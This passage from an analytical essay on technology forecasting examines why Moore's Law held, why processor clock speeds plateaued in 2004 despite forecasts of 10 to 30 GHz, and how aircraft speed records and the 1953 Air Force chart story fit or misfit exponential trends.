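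A greater difficulty for this explanation is that memory chips kept improving when American companies fell behind. Around 1980 most American manufacturers tried new techniques in their 64-kilobit memory chips, hoping for a head start on the next generation, but ran into delays. Japanese companies improved their existing 16-kilobit designs instead and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they had three-quarters of the world market for DRAM.

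Before the Japanese entered the market, delays like these would probably have postponed the whole generation of chips. Now a late company lost sales, and because the cost of making a memory chip fell rapidly as output rose, it had to match low prices while its own costs were still high. The American companies discovered that aiming too far ahead was also dangerous. Competition discouraged companies from going either slower or faster, as MacKenzie found with supercomputers, and it would have done so even if nobody had heard of Moore's Law.

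### Why smaller transistors paid

Promotion and competition could not have kept the trend going if transistors had worked worse as they shrank, as people commonly assumed in the 1960s they would. In 1967 Moore asked Mead how small transistors could get, and Mead calculated that shrinking would improve them. Smaller transistors were faster and used less power, a combination engineers call Dennard scaling, which lasted until the early 2000s. For several decades, chip makers mostly avoided the usual engineering problem of having to give up one quality to gain another.

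Putting many transistors on one chip was also less wasteful than sceptics expected. In the early 1960s only 10% to 20% of transistors worked, but neighbouring transistors often failed together. Chris Mack, a lithography specialist writing in IEEE Spectrum, compares many defects to splashes of paint, which can ruin two neighbouring transistors at once. A chip with eight transistors therefore worked about as often as a single transistor did. If each transistor had failed independently, a circuit of six would have worked only once in about 15,600 attempts, even with 20% of transistors working (0.2⁶).

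Finished silicon cost about the same per unit of area for decades. Moore put it at about a billion dollars an acre, or $25 per square centimetre. At a constant cost per unit of area, halving a transistor's area halves its cost. Mack gives three reasons why the cost per unit of area stayed constant. The share of working chips rose from around 20% in the 1970s to between 80% and 90%. Wafers became larger, so a single step could process more chips. Lithography machines became 100 times as expensive over 35 years, but also 100 times as fast.

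Some of these gains cannot happen again. Raising the share of working chips from 20% to 85% more than quadruples output from the same silicon, but going from 85% to 100% adds only 18%. Between about 2005 and 2015, the cost per unit of area rose by about 10% a year while the area of a transistor shrank by about 25%. The cost of a transistor therefore changed each year by a factor of

1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825.

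The cost per transistor fell by 17.5% a year. It would have fallen by 25% a year if the cost of silicon per unit area had stayed constant, and it would stop falling if that cost rose by 33% a year.

These physical and economic returns best explain why chips could improve for so long, but they explain little about the pace. Shrinking transistors would have been profitable even if each halving had taken four years, and a company can profit from a smaller transistor without knowing in advance when its engineers will be able to make one.

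### Learning through production

Walden Rhines, former chief executive of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, attributes the falling costs to experience. According to van Gerven, Rhines plots the inflation-adjusted cost of a switch against the total number of switches ever made, on logarithmic axes. The points form a straight line from vacuum tubes through separate transistors to integrated circuits. Such a line is called an experience curve, and it means that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

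Rhines's explanation covers the years before Moore's forecast and does not require anyone to believe in a trend. It also links the pace of improvement to production growth, which can be measured, because costs should fall faster when production grows faster.

Cause and effect can run both ways, because people find more uses for switches as they become cheaper and so buy more. Costs can fall because a company builds a bigger factory, even if its engineers have learned nothing. When production grows at a steady rate, a cost that falls with experience also falls exponentially over time, so the record of chips alone can hardly show whether experience or time matters. After 2005, manufacturing a square centimetre of silicon became more expensive, even though the industry had more experience than ever. Rhines can reply that his curve concerns the cost of a switch, which was still falling.

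### Rising research effort

A chart of chip density leaves out how much work it took to keep the line straight. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated this by treating growth as a product:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) found that doubling chip density at the familiar rate required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), reporting on an earlier version of the work, put the decline in research productivity at about 6.8% a year. At that rate, the industry had to double its research effort about every ten years to keep chip density growing at the same pace.

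With only as many researchers as in the early 1970s, each as productive as those of the 2010s, the doubling time would be 36 years instead of two. This exaggerates the slowdown that would have occurred if companies had hired no more researchers, because they would have used up the easier ideas more slowly and productivity would have fallen less. But the calculation still shows that it is misleading to regard the trend as something that continued by itself.

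The estimate does not explain why companies kept spending more. They may have done so partly because many set their research budgets by a rule of thumb. MacKenzie cites the supercomputer maker Cray Research, which spent 15% of its revenue on research and development. Under such a rule, research grows with sales, and better chips lead to more sales. An 18-fold increase in research then needs an 18-fold increase in revenue, which is possible for a young industry but harder for one that already sells to nearly everyone.

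Rising research effort cannot by itself explain why chips improved so much faster than most products. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort also rose substantially in other industries.

### Successive S-curves

A long exponential trend can also come from several technologies that each level off. Kelly describes the improvement of hard disks as a series of overlapping curves that together look like a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

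In the hypothetical example below, each technology's performance doubles every year at first, then levels off at a ceiling ten times as high as the previous technology's. Each technology reaches half its ceiling ten years after its predecessor did. Buyers always choose the best technology available. The last column shows a straight trend line that rises tenfold per decade.

| Year | Technology A | Technology B | Technology C | Best available | Trend line |
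|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.1 | below 0.1 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 9.7 | 3 | below 0.1 | 9.7 | 16 |
| 15 | 10 | 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 10 | 97 | 30 | 97 | 158 |
| 25 | 10 | 100 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 30 | 10 | 100 | 970 | 970 | 1,581 |
| 35 | 10 | 100 | 999 | 999 | 5,000 |

Up to year 30, the best available technology stays within a factor of about 2.4 of the trend line, a small gap on a chart that covers several factors of ten. Then the trend stops, because the example has no technology D. An observer in year 30 could not have known from the chart that the trend would stop. Performance was 39% below the line, but it had been equally far below in years 10 and 20 and recovered both times.

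Chips partly fit this description. In the 1970s manufacturers used at least 11 families of circuit design, and one after another turned out to have a flaw that ruled it out for more complex chips. By the 1980s almost all important products used a single type, called MOS. Lithography fits less well. Engineers in the late 1970s expected the standard optical method to become useless by the mid-1980s, and some companies developed expensive replacements. Instead, gradual improvements kept the old method going for decades. The trend continued because the old method could be improved much further than people thought, so no successor had to arrive on time.

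The S-curves do not explain why some successors arrived on time. Expectations may be the reason. The designer of the ETA10 turned to parallel processors because faster chips alone would not give him the tenfold increase he thought he needed.

### Kelly's case for inevitability

Kelly concludes that exponential progress in chips was inevitable once people had discovered how to build circuits on a small scale. This is a form of technological determinism, the view that technologies develop by an inner logic largely independent of human choices. He accepts that expectations guide investment but argues that they cannot be the main cause of this progress.

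One of Kelly's reasons is that such trends begin before anyone notices them. The storage density of magnetic disks started to grow exponentially in 1956, nine years before Moore's article and about fifty years before anyone named the trend Kryder's law. The cost of reading DNA was already falling exponentially when the biophysicist Rob Carlson published his graphs of it, and some reviewers said they knew of no evidence for the fall. Kelly also cites a graph by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that traces the trend in computing back to 1900.

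He also argues that belief has not produced similar curves in other technologies. Investors would gladly have believed in batteries or solar panels that improved as fast as chips, but neither improved that fast. Car engines and electric motors have not improved exponentially. The technologies that did, such as chips, disks and DNA sequencing, all work on a very small scale, where energy is less of a constraint. Rates differed even within computing. Processor power doubled every 21 months and memory density every 16, which over ten years produces 52-fold and 181-fold growth. Companies with similar engineers and investors got different results, so the technology itself must matter.

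That last argument is persuasive, and because these trends began before any law describing them was published, belief in such a law cannot have been their original cause. Solar panels were a poor example, though. Kelly thought in 2009 that their price was not falling exponentially, but van Gerven lists both solar cells and batteries among the technologies with a learning curve like that of chips. Kelly also says that chips improved at a constant rate for fifty years, but the slowdown after 1975 and the uneven record of Intel's processors contradict this.

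Kelly's evidence on disks supports a different conclusion from the one he draws. By his account, IBM set the rate of improvement from 1956 until about 1990. It owned the patents, and a modest rate let it keep its profit margins high. When competitors with smaller disks began to improve faster, IBM ordered a higher rate, and competition then raised it further.

| Period | Yearly increase in disk density | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
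|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 to about 1990 | 25% | 37 months | 9-fold |
| IBM's target from 1990 | 60% | 18 months | 110-fold |
| Late 1990s onwards | More than 100% | Less than 12 months | More than 1,000-fold |

Kelly cites no IBM document for this. If the claim is right, the disk trend followed one company's commercial plan for much of its first fifty years, when it had no name. An early start therefore does not show that a trend was independent of human decisions. Telecommunications is a similar case. The internet pioneer Larry Roberts told Kelly that the cost of sending data halved every 79 months until deregulation in about 1993, and every 12 months once optical fibre and competition arrived.

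Kelly thinks the progression of Moore's Law is inevitable but concedes that its pace depends on economic conditions such as the number of engineers and the size of the economy. Mody therefore overstates Kelly's view when he says Kelly believes people can do little to speed the trend up. The two still disagree about whether the trend could have failed to happen, and no evidence can settle that. Mody thinks that a collapse of the world economy or of the market for processors would have left companies without the money or the motive to continue. Kelly thinks that even a worldwide Soviet system would have discovered the same trend, only more slowly.

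### Forecasts of the end

People have repeatedly predicted when Moore's Law would end. The table includes one forecast, by Craig Barrett, that it would continue.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| IBM scientists, 1978 | Ten years left | Chips were still improving exponentially in 1988 |
| IBM scientists, 1988 | Ten years left | Chips were still improving exponentially in 1998 |
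| Moore, date unknown | An end at features of 250 nanometres | The industry passed that size in 1997 |
| Len Jelinek, 2009 | The law would stop driving chip manufacturing after 2014 | Transistors kept shrinking, but with smaller savings |
| Carl Anderson of IBM, 2009 | The end was at hand | Transistors kept shrinking |
| Craig Barrett of Intel, 2009 | Another 10 to 15 years of shrinking | Broadly correct |
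| Mack, 2015 | Transistor costs might start to rise in about 2015 | Hard to check, because chip makers keep their costs private |

All but the last of these predictions come from Kelly, who gives no references for the IBM forecasts or for Moore's, so their exact wording is uncertain. The list is also selected on the outcome. Because the trend continued, writers repeat failed predictions of its end as amusing mistakes, while few people collect cases in which the industry was too optimistic. For example, extreme ultraviolet lithography entered large-scale production only around 2019, some fifteen years after the earliest planned date.

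The forecasts also concern different things. Jelinek and Mack were writing about economics, and transistors can go on shrinking after they have stopped getting much cheaper. Mack expected progress to continue after 2015, with companies increasingly combining different functions on one chip, but without the regular schedule that shrinking had given them.

As of 2026, chipmakers are still making transistors smaller. TSMC of Taiwan, the largest manufacturer of chips for other companies, began large-scale production of what it calls 2-nanometre chips in late 2025. Intel began producing chips with a comparable process, 18A, the same year. These process names no longer correspond to the size of any part of the transistor.

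Whether Moore's Law still holds depends on what one counts. The Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million transistors, and doubling that number every two years gives 172 billion in 2024. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, announced that year, exceeds this with 208 billion, but they are split evenly between two large pieces of silicon joined together. Blackwell falls short if one counts only the 104 billion transistors on a single piece, as Moore counted components in 1965.

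### Which explanations could have failed

An explanation deserves more credit if it led to a forecast that might have been wrong. Mead's explanation led to one in the 1960s, when he calculated that transistors would work better as they got smaller. People commonly assumed the opposite, and a few experiments could have refuted him. The roadmaps were plans, but they also contained forecasts, because they set dates that the industry could miss and sometimes did.

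Bloom and colleagues published their estimate after the fact, but later data can test its implication that progress should slow if research productivity keeps falling and companies stop increasing their research effort. Rhines's curve is partly testable, because the cost of a switch should fall by the same percentage with every doubling of production. His claim that costs will fall "indefinitely" is much harder to test. He gives no date and lets any future technology count as a switch, so he could call any pause temporary.

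MacKenzie and Lécuyer both tried to explain what had happened, not to forecast. But MacKenzie's argument implies that the pace should change when expectations change, even if the physics stays the same. IBM's higher target for disks looks like an example, but IBM increased its research spending at the same time, so we can't tell from this case how much the target itself contributed.

Stacked S-curves fit almost any record, because a historian can always divide a long trend into shorter ones afterwards. They produce a forecast only if someone names the next technology and says when it will arrive. In 2009 Anderson named stacked transistors, optical computers and accelerators (which speed up existing circuits) as candidates to succeed ordinary chips, but he gave no dates for them.

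Kelly goes further and writes that Moore's Law, "redefined", will never end, since people will find a new measure to plot whenever an old one levels off. That makes the law impossible to refute. He also concedes that the slope depends on the society, and that computing power might double every month or every decade, which removes most of the law's value as a forecast. Over the ten years that Moore was asked to predict in 1965, the first rate would multiply computing power by 2¹²⁰ and the second would double it.

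## The end of rising processor clock speeds

A processor works in steps timed by an electronic clock, and its clock speed is the number of steps per second. Intel's 8088 of 1979 ran at 5 megahertz (MHz), or 5 million steps a second. By the end of 2004, Intel's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz (GHz), 760 times as fast. Then speeds almost stopped rising, although the number of transistors on a chip kept growing. Before this happened, engineers had published both warnings about heat and forecasts of 10, 20 and 30 GHz.

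### Dennard's rules

*Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) describes how to shrink a transistor without making the chip hotter. An engineer divides the voltage and every length in the transistor, including the thickness of its insulating layer, by a factor k, and multiplies the concentration of the impurities added to the silicon by k. The electric field inside the transistor is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same, and the small transistor behaves like the large one.

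The effect on heat follows in a few steps. Capacitance, the charge a transistor stores per volt, is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulator. The area falls by k² and the thickness by k, so capacitance falls by k. The transistor then switches k times as fast, and the clock can run k times as fast too. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is capacitance, V is voltage and f is frequency. After shrinking, it becomes

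(C/k) × (V/k)² × (kf) = CV²f / k².

The transistor's area also falls by a factor of k², so power per unit of area stays constant. If k is 1.4, twice as many transistors fit on the same chip and run 1.4 times as fast, and the chip gives off no more heat. Dennard and colleagues tested the rules by building transistors in two sizes, with k equal to 5. When they rescaled the graphs by that factor, the measurements for the two sizes looked much the same.

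Chip makers never followed these rules exactly. According to Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, they kept the voltage at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, then lowered it. They also doubled clock speeds with each generation, although k was only about 1.4. The other factor of 1.4 came from dividing the work into smaller steps, so each step took less time. Power per unit of area therefore rose 30-fold, even while voltages fell roughly as Dennard had recommended.

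### Why voltage stopped falling

A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold. Below the threshold a little current still leaks through, and this leakage grows about tenfold for every 0.1 volts that designers lower the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 volts would increase the leakage about a hundredfold. Designers could lower only the supply voltage, but a transistor's speed depends on the gap between the supply voltage and the threshold, so the chip would slow down.

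Dennard and colleagues pointed out this problem in 1974, writing that the behaviour below the threshold "does not scale as desired" because it depends on temperature instead of size. They considered cooling the transistor by the same factor k, to about −215 °C for their fivefold reduction, but this would have upset other parts of the scheme. Semiconductor Engineering's *Dennard's Law* wrongly states that the original paper ignored leakage. Leakage was too small to matter much in most chips of the time.

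It mattered by the early 2000s. Thresholds were so low that leakage took up a noticeable share of a chip's power, and the supply voltage fell slowly or not at all. If voltage stays fixed while everything else follows Dennard's rules, the power per transistor becomes

(C/k) × V² × (kf) = CV²f.

Each transistor now uses as much power as before, but k² times as many fit in the same area. With k at 1.4, power per unit of area doubles every generation and reaches 32 times its original level after five generations. If designers keep the clock speed constant, power per unit of area grows by a factor of only 1.4 per generation and reaches about five times its original level over the same period.

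### Forecasts of 10, 20 and 30 gigahertz

Intel's Pentium 4 started at 1.5 GHz in 2000, and the company expected much higher clock speeds. *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race* (Bekker, 2000) reported its plans for a new transistor. A few months later Patrick Gelsinger, soon to be Intel's chief technology officer, gave a forecast for 2010 at an engineering conference and called it bold (Gelsinger, 2001, *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*). In June Intel (2001) announced a still smaller transistor and gave an earlier date. The day after Intel launched a 2 GHz chip, the executive Paul Otellini claimed to developers that the existing Pentium 4 design had room for a fivefold increase (Otellini, 2001, *Keynote Transcript*). Gelsinger repeated the top of his forecast range at a trade show (Route Fifty, 2002, *Intel exec*).

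The industry's international roadmap also set out clock speeds, which *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) reproduces. Andrew Kahng chaired the group responsible for the roadmap's chapter on chip design.

| Date of forecast | Source | Clock speed | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | Bekker, on Intel's plans | 10 GHz | 2005 to 2010 |
| February 2001 | Gelsinger | 20 to 30 GHz | 2010 |
| June 2001 | Intel | Nearly 20 GHz | About 2007 |
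| August 2001 | Otellini | 10 GHz | Within the lifetime of the Pentium 4 design |
| 2001 | Roadmap, in Kahng | 4.0 GHz | 2004 |
| 2001 | Roadmap, in Kahng | 11.5 GHz | 2010 |
| 2001 | Roadmap, in Kahng | 28.8 GHz | 2016 |
| March 2002 | Gelsinger, in Route Fifty | 30 GHz in a typical desktop | 2010 |

None of these forecasters simply extended the trend of the 1990s. Clock speeds had almost doubled every two years in that decade, and doubling at that pace would have taken them from 1.5 GHz in 2000 to 48 GHz in 2010. Gelsinger's range was lower, and the roadmap's figure was lower still, because it assumed a doubling about every three years until 2010 and every five years after that. In 2010 Intel's desktop processors still ran below 4 GHz. The roadmap's figure was about three times the actual speed, and Gelsinger's was at least five times.

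These figures may exaggerate what engineers believed. Intel was promoting its products, and the roadmap's numbers were partly targets. Kahng himself listed the tension between "requirement" and "prediction" as one of several in the roadmap.

Kahng's slides include a scenario "without innovation" that came close to the real clock speed in 2011 by accident. In it, the clock speed starts at 0.6 GHz in 1999 and doubles every four years until 2005, then every six years. That gives 3.4 GHz in 2011, close to the real figure, but only about 1.4 GHz in 2004, when the real figure was 3.8 GHz. Actual speeds rose much faster than the scenario and then stopped rising. Anyone who now presents the scenario as the correct forecast is choosing it because they know the outcome.

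### The plateau and the move to several cores

In May 2004 Intel cancelled the next version of the Pentium 4, code-named Tejas (Burt, 2004, *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon*). It brought forward chips with two cores, or two processors on one piece of silicon. In July it postponed a 4 GHz Pentium 4 until early 2005, and on 14 October it cancelled it. An Intel spokesman gave no specific reason, though an analyst suspected heat and power (Semiconductor Digest, 2004). Another Intel spokesman, quoted in InternetNews' *Intel Abandons 4GHz Pentium Plans*, said the company could make a 4 GHz Pentium but needed "more resources to do it successfully in high volume".

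Observers disagreed about what the cancellation meant. The Register (2004) wrote that Intel would probably pass 4 GHz in 2006. *Intel cancels plans for faster Pentium chips* (London, 2004), in the Financial Times, described the end of a 30-year strategy for improving computers. The Financial Times article turned out to be right, but on the day of the announcement a reader could reasonably have taken the cancellation for a delay.

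The official forecasts took longer to change. Berkeley Lab notes that the 2005 roadmap still predicted clock rates of over 12 GHz, and that by 2006 a single core was nearly three times slower than the old trend implied. The roadmap's forecasts became much more pessimistic only in the 2007 edition. Twenty years after the cancellation, the fastest desktop processors reached about 6 GHz in short bursts. Doubling every two years over that time would have raised speeds about a thousandfold.

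Extra cores offered another way to use the transistors. Gelsinger had already recommended them in 2001. He cited his colleague Fred Pollack's observation that a new processor design took up twice the area of the old one and ran only 1.4 times as fast. Two copies of the old design would fill the same area and could do nearly twice the work. Two cores at half speed also use less power than one at full speed, since slower circuits need less energy for each operation. But a program gains almost nothing from a second core if each step depends on the one before, because the work can't be divided.

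### Whether anyone foresaw the stop

Warnings about heat were common before 2004, and many came from the companies that were forecasting higher speeds. Gelsinger predicted 20 to 30 GHz, but in the same paper he showed that processors would need impossible amounts of power by 2008 if existing trends continued. The Register (2001) reported his joke that nobody wants to carry a nuclear reactor onto a plane in their laptop. That November, Intel (2001) quoted its head of components research, Gerald Marcyk, calling power and heat "the biggest issues for this decade". He still aimed to make chips that ran ten times as fast and used no more power.

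In the slides, Kahng warned that both the "speed knob" and the "power knob" were running out, and that clock speeds would no longer double with each generation. The roadmap used the term "red brick" for a requirement that nobody knew how to meet. Its 1999 edition warned that a wall of red bricks could block further progress by 2005, and the 2001 edition moved the date to as early as 2003. The 2001 plan for reaching higher clock speeds also showed signs of trouble, since it lowered the threshold voltage of fast processors from 0.19 volts to 0.003 and allowed leakage to rise a thousandfold by 2016.

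The people who gave these warnings thought heat would stop progress if engineers carried on as before, but most of them expected engineers to find something better. They had good reason to, because the industry had done so before. In the 1980s chips made with a technology called nMOS had become too hot, and manufacturers switched to CMOS, which used about a tenth of the power.

Jan Rabaey warned in a 1995 textbook that power was becoming a dominant concern again and that this time no new technology seemed ready to help. Clock speeds then rose for another nine years. The 2003 edition repeated the sentence, only a year before the rise ended. The industry had already solved an earlier heat problem, the 1995 warning had come far too soon, and predictions that transistors would stop shrinking had also failed.

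The lack of a replacement, which Rabaey pointed out, did set this problem apart from the earlier one. CMOS had existed since 1963, so manufacturers in the 1980s already had a technology to switch to. But in 2001 Intel had promising candidates too, including a new insulating material that cut leakage through the gate by a factor of more than 10,000. Intel (2007) announced processors with new gate materials about two years later than it had hoped. The new materials reduced leakage through the insulator, but leakage below the threshold remained, and clock speeds did not recover. It would have been hard to know in 2001 that solving one kind of leakage would not be enough.

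A post about forecasting on an online forum recommended predicting processor speeds from a detailed knowledge of how chips work, and noted that the old trend had broken down in 2004 for reasons engineers understood. One commenter replied that this "sounds like hindsight bias". To count the case as a success for that method, the commenter wanted evidence that nearly all the experts who used it had predicted the breakdown, and that they hadn't wrongly predicted one earlier.

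A software developer answered that the limit had been obvious in their circles, because light travels only 15 centimetres in one clock cycle at 2 GHz. This is weak evidence, because it is a memory recorded years after the outcome, the kind that Fischhoff and Beyth found unreliable. The explanation also fits poorly, because at 3.8 GHz light still travels nearly 8 centimetres per cycle, several times the width of a Pentium 4. Signals on a chip are slower than light, as the developer acknowledged, but heat was the more immediate limit.

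A researcher who had studied the roadmaps gave a better reply. Engineers had identified the main leakage problems long in advance and predicted quite accurately when they would occur. In a 1995 paper, for example, Dennard and two colleagues expected leakage to stay manageable until 2004. However, the researcher found many warnings that progress might stop around 2003 to 2005 and no predictions that it would. When the researcher asked whether the roadmap's high clock speeds had been wishful thinking, Dennard declined to judge, but remarked that betting against Moore's Law "was often a losing game".

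The reply answers half of the objection. The causes were in print before 2004, some with dates, so it is not hindsight bias to say that engineers knew about them, though it would be to say they knew speeds would stop rising. But the commenter's demand for near-unanimity is too strict. An expert who had given a plateau by 2005 a one-in-three chance would have made a useful forecast even if most colleagues disagreed. The researcher found nobody who had published such an estimate, so we can't tell how likely experts considered a plateau.

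### Transistor counts kept rising

On 30 August 2004, six weeks before cancelling its 4 GHz chip, Intel (2004) announced that it was still developing a new manufacturing process every two years "in accordance with Moore's Law". The claim was reasonable. Intel's data sheet for a 4 GHz Pentium 4 lists 169 million transistors, about four times the 42 million of the first Pentium 4 in 2000, so the count had doubled about every two years.

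Two of Intel's long-range forecasts covered both transistors and speed, so they show how much a forecast's accuracy depends on the measure used. The actual figures below are for the Pentium 4 of 2000 and the Core i7-980X, a six-core desktop processor from 2010.

| Forecast | Transistors, forecast | Transistors, actual | Clock speed, forecast | Clock speed, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel in 1989, for 2000 | 50 million | 42 million | Over 250 MHz | 1,500 MHz |
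| Gelsinger in 2001, for 2010 | 1 billion | 1.17 billion | 20 to 30 GHz | 3.3 GHz |

Both transistor forecasts were within 20% of the actual number. The clock speed forecasts were wrong by a factor of six or more, the first too low and the second too high. Gelsinger had helped write the 1989 forecast, and in 2001 he described how badly it had underestimated clock speeds. That mistake may have encouraged him to predict higher speeds the second time.

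Moore's Law held throughout the decade if it is defined by the number of transistors, but ended in 2004 if it is defined by clock speed. *Live Law, Dying Corollaries* (2005) used the first definition and treated higher clock speeds as a former consequence of the law. If the law is defined by computing power, whether it held depends on how well a program can use several cores.

Transistor counts kept growing despite the heat because designers held clock speeds down and used many of the new transistors for memory, which Gelsinger said needed about a tenth as much power as the circuits that do the calculating. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that chips could not have gained transistors for so many decades without Dennard scaling, since they would eventually have melted. That is plausible for the decades when speeds were also rising, but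 transistor counts kept growing after Dennard scaling ended.

At an Intel event in 2007, Gelsinger teased Moore for having predicted many years earlier that Moore's law would end, telling him, "We didn't listen to you" (Moore and Gelsinger, 2007). By then Intel had abandoned the 4 GHz Pentium 4, and the typical desktop computer ran far below the 30 GHz that Gelsinger had forecast for 2010.

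## Aircraft speed and the trend that stopped

Between 1903 and 1965, the speed of the fastest aircraft rose from about 50 to more than 3,300 km/h. It has hardly risen since, and the official record for a crewed jet dates from 1976. Some writers treat this as a standard example of a trend that ended. Others add rockets to the same chart and present it as a trend that predicted the space age.

### The speed records

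The first speed in the table is the Wright brothers' own estimate, and the others are official records.

| Date | Aircraft | Speed (km/h) | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1903 | Wright Flyer | About 50 | |
| September 1913 | Deperdussin Monocoque | 204 | 5 years |
| November 1923 | Curtiss R2C-1 | 429 | 9 years |
| October 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 seaplane | 709 | 15 years |
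| November 1945 | Gloster Meteor | 976 | 24 years |
| October 1953 | F-100 Super Sabre | 1,215 | 25 years |
| May 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | 3,332 | 8 years |
| July 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | 3,530 | 135 years |

Growth slowed for most of the first fifty years, so a straight trend line on a logarithmic axis fits poorly. A least-squares fit to the records standing at the end of 1910, 1920, 1930, 1940 and 1950 gives a doubling time of about 13 years. Extended to July 1976, that line reaches 5,300 km/h, 1.5 times the speed of the SR-71. Extended to today, it reaches about 81,000 km/h, 23 times the record.

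A forecaster in 1953 who extrapolated only the most recent pace, a doubling every 25 years, would have predicted about 2,300 km/h for 1976, a third too low. Neither method would have predicted twelve years of rapid growth followed by almost none.

Later accounts make this history look smoother than it was. Kevin Kelly's post on The Technium gives the Wrights' speed as 6.8 km/h on their first flight and 60 km/h two years later, a ninefold jump. But the 6.8 figure was in miles per hour, and it was measured over the ground against a strong wind. Their airspeed rose by only about a fifth. Kelly also quotes Carl Anderson of IBM, who said in 2009 that aircraft performance grew exponentially until it reached the speed of sound. For speed, nearly the opposite happened. The official record first passed the speed of sound in 1955, and over the next ten years it increased by a factor of two and a half.

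### The story of the 1953 chart

Kelly opens his post in 1953, when, he writes, the US Air Force's Office of Scientific Research plotted the speeds of the fastest aircraft to help plan what to build. He quotes Damien Broderick, who wrote in his book *The Spike* that the curve implied machines could reach orbital speed "within four years". The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957.

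Simple extrapolation from the aircraft records that Kelly lists could not have produced this forecast. Orbital speed is about 28,000 km/h, 23 times the 1953 record, and the trend line fitted above reaches it in 2007. To reach it by 1957, aircraft would have had to double their speed every ten months. Whoever drew the chart must have included rockets, bent the curve sharply upwards, or both.

The earliest account found is by G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer and science fiction writer. In *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, Stine (1961) wrote that the office drew the curve to persuade the Air Force that space flight was coming, and that its officers predicted orbital velocity for late 1957 and escape velocity, the speed needed to leave the Earth's gravity, soon afterwards. Stine worked closely with a former chief of the office, Colonel William O. Davis, who may have told him about it,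 but he wrote his account more than three years after Sputnik.

No 1953 document containing or describing the chart has turned up. The image file in Kelly's post is named "Martino72-43", which suggests he took his graph from a 1972 book by Joseph Martino. As an Air Force major, Martino had worked at the same office, according to the preface of a volume he edited with Oberbeck. His book, Robert Ayres's writings on forecasting or the Air Force's archives may hold an earlier source. Until someone finds one, nobody can tell whether the officers named 1957, gave a range of dates or drew several curves. A forecast of "soon" could easily have become "late in 1957" once people knew about Sputnik.

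Kelly also writes, wrongly, that none of the technology existed in 1953 and that only a curve on paper suggested it was possible. According to Hall's *Origins of U.S. Space Policy*, General Arnold, the commander of the Army Air Forces, told the Secretary of War in 1945 that the United States would soon build "space ships capable of operating outside the atmosphere". Engineers calculated in the 1940s that a rocket with several stages could reach orbital speed using existing knowledge. In 1952 the government's aeronautical research committee approved modest research on flight at speeds up to escape velocity.

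The chart, if it existed, was also not clearly a self-fulfilling prophecy. The Air Force got permission for preliminary satellite work only in 1954 and received little money for it until 1956, and the Soviet Union then launched the first satellite.

Published forecasts support Kelly's claim that most people expected space flight much later. The editor who reprinted Stine's essay collected several of these forecasts in her introduction.

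| Forecast | First person in space or orbit | First person on the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| I. M. Levitt, planetarium director, shortly after Sputnik | 1968 | About 2000 |
| *Look* magazine, early 1958 | 1970 to 1980 | 1990s |
| Stine, about 1958 | 1967 | No date given |
| *Look* magazine, January 1960 | By the end of 1961 | 1967 to 1969 |
| What happened | 1961 | 1969 |

Stine's date is hard to reconcile with the story of the chart. Either he had not heard of the chart by 1958 or he did not trust it enough to apply it to crewed flight. *Look* based both its timetables on pooled expert opinion. The second, two years after the first, put the Moon landing more than twenty years earlier and was right about both events. A trend line is unlikely to explain that change, because Sputnik and the rocket programmes had given the experts much better evidence.

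### Joining aircraft and rockets

Stine's curve was an envelope curve, a line drawn across the tops of the curves for successive technologies. He started with people running at 10 mph in 30,000 BC, then added horses, ships, trains, aircraft and rockets. The speed of each type of vehicle rose and then levelled off, but a faster type replaced it, so the envelope kept climbing. The stacked S-curves that Kelly uses for computing are built the same way.

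The apparent growth rate depends on which vehicles the analyst includes. *Speculative Extrapolation* (2024) reports a three-hundredfold increase in the top speed of human vehicles between 1900 and 1960, a doubling about every seven years. Aircraft alone became about 49 times as fast between 1903 and 1959, doubling in speed every ten years.

*Anticipating the Next Technology* (2021) advises anyone looking for a technology trend to formulate a measure "that exhibits a trend over time". This is a practical way to start, but it can lead to selection on the outcome, because the analyst chooses a measure that already shows a trend.

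In 1953 it was far from obvious that rockets belonged on the same chart as aircraft. A rocket could not carry passengers between cities or return to base and fly again. Around that time, engineers were also considering a nuclear ramjet, an air-breathing engine that might circle the Earth indefinitely. Sputnik showed that rockets would be the technology to reach orbital speed. By 1960 the industry's trade association, AIA, could treat aircraft and rockets as part of the same trend. Its *Aerospace Forecast of Technical Requirements* (1960) predicted that people would enter space within the decade, and cited the mere sixty years since the start of American aviation as a sign of how quickly technology was advancing.

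Rockets kept raising the record speed for only a few more years. The X-15 rocket plane reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, and the crew of Apollo 10 reached about 39,900 km/h while returning from the Moon in 1969. Reynolds (2012) quotes the anthropologist David Graeber, who pointed out that nobody had travelled faster since.

The trend line fitted to aircraft speed records from before 1953 happens to reach 39,900 km/h, the record set by Apollo 10, in about 2014. Someone that year could have chosen "fastest crewed vehicle" as the measure and announced that the line had been exactly right for sixty years. But the Apollo 10 record was by then 45 years old, and the fastest jet had reached only an eleventh of the speed the line predicted.

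### Stine's forecast of infinite speed

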